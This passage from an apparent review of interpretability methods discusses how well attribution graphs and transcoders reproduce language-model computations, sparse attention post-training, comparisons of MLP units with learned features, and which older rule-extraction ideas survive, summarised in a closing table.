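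A graph can also reproduce the original model's output through different steps. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features in the original model. The graph's influence scores predicted the effects on other features fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But when they made the same change in both the original model and the graph's model, the results differed increasingly over later layers, especially in size. They also give an example of a likely mismatch. In transcoders trained separately for each layer, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merges each repeated feature into one, so the graph doesn't show this process.

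Fixing the attention weights also means that the graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. In the DAG example, "National" has almost no visible influence, possibly because its main role was to direct attention. A later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, adds a way to break down attention too. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) retrained GPT-2 to use fewer attention connections. Explaining 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. As with the pruned networks of the 1990s, the simpler explanation applies to the retrained model rather than the original.

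### Back to individual units?

Thrun objected in 1995 that a single hidden unit doesn't usually stand for a clear concept. The same belief led researchers to replace units with learned features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that units and learned features overlap more than expected. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, between 58% and 83% of feature activations came from features that closely matched a single MLP unit. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match the MLP's own derivatives.

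They also kept only the most active units in each MLP layer and trained a linear correction for the output. This reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reproduced the MLP outputs less well. Ameisen and colleagues, who did not use such a correction, had found units much worse than transcoders.

Units can only partly substitute for learned features. Their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of learned features, but their weaker ones mixed several meanings. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best unit almost never did. Thrun's objection therefore still applies to much of a unit's activity, though less to its strongest responses.

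### Which ideas survive?

Scores based on weights alone have had mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues computed the weights between features without reference to any prompt, much as the connection weights method does for inputs. Interference between features often made the results hard to interpret. When they kept only features active on at least ten of 10,000 addition problems, most of the connections made sense.

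The older ideas have fared differently:

| Older idea | Use in language models | Current form |
|---|---|---|
| If-then rules or trees over the inputs | Abandoned for open-ended text | Narrow tasks with few features |
| Rules read from weights | On internal features | Skip-gram, absence and counting rules |
| Finite automata | Largely abandoned | Recurrent networks with few symbols |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | Unchanged | Scores for tokens |
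| Relevance propagation | On inputs, with new rules for attention | Scores for tokens |
| First-order estimate of removing an input | On internal activations | Attribution patching |
| Weight × activation | On internal features | Connections in attribution graphs |
| Weights alone | On internal features | Connections between features within a narrow task |
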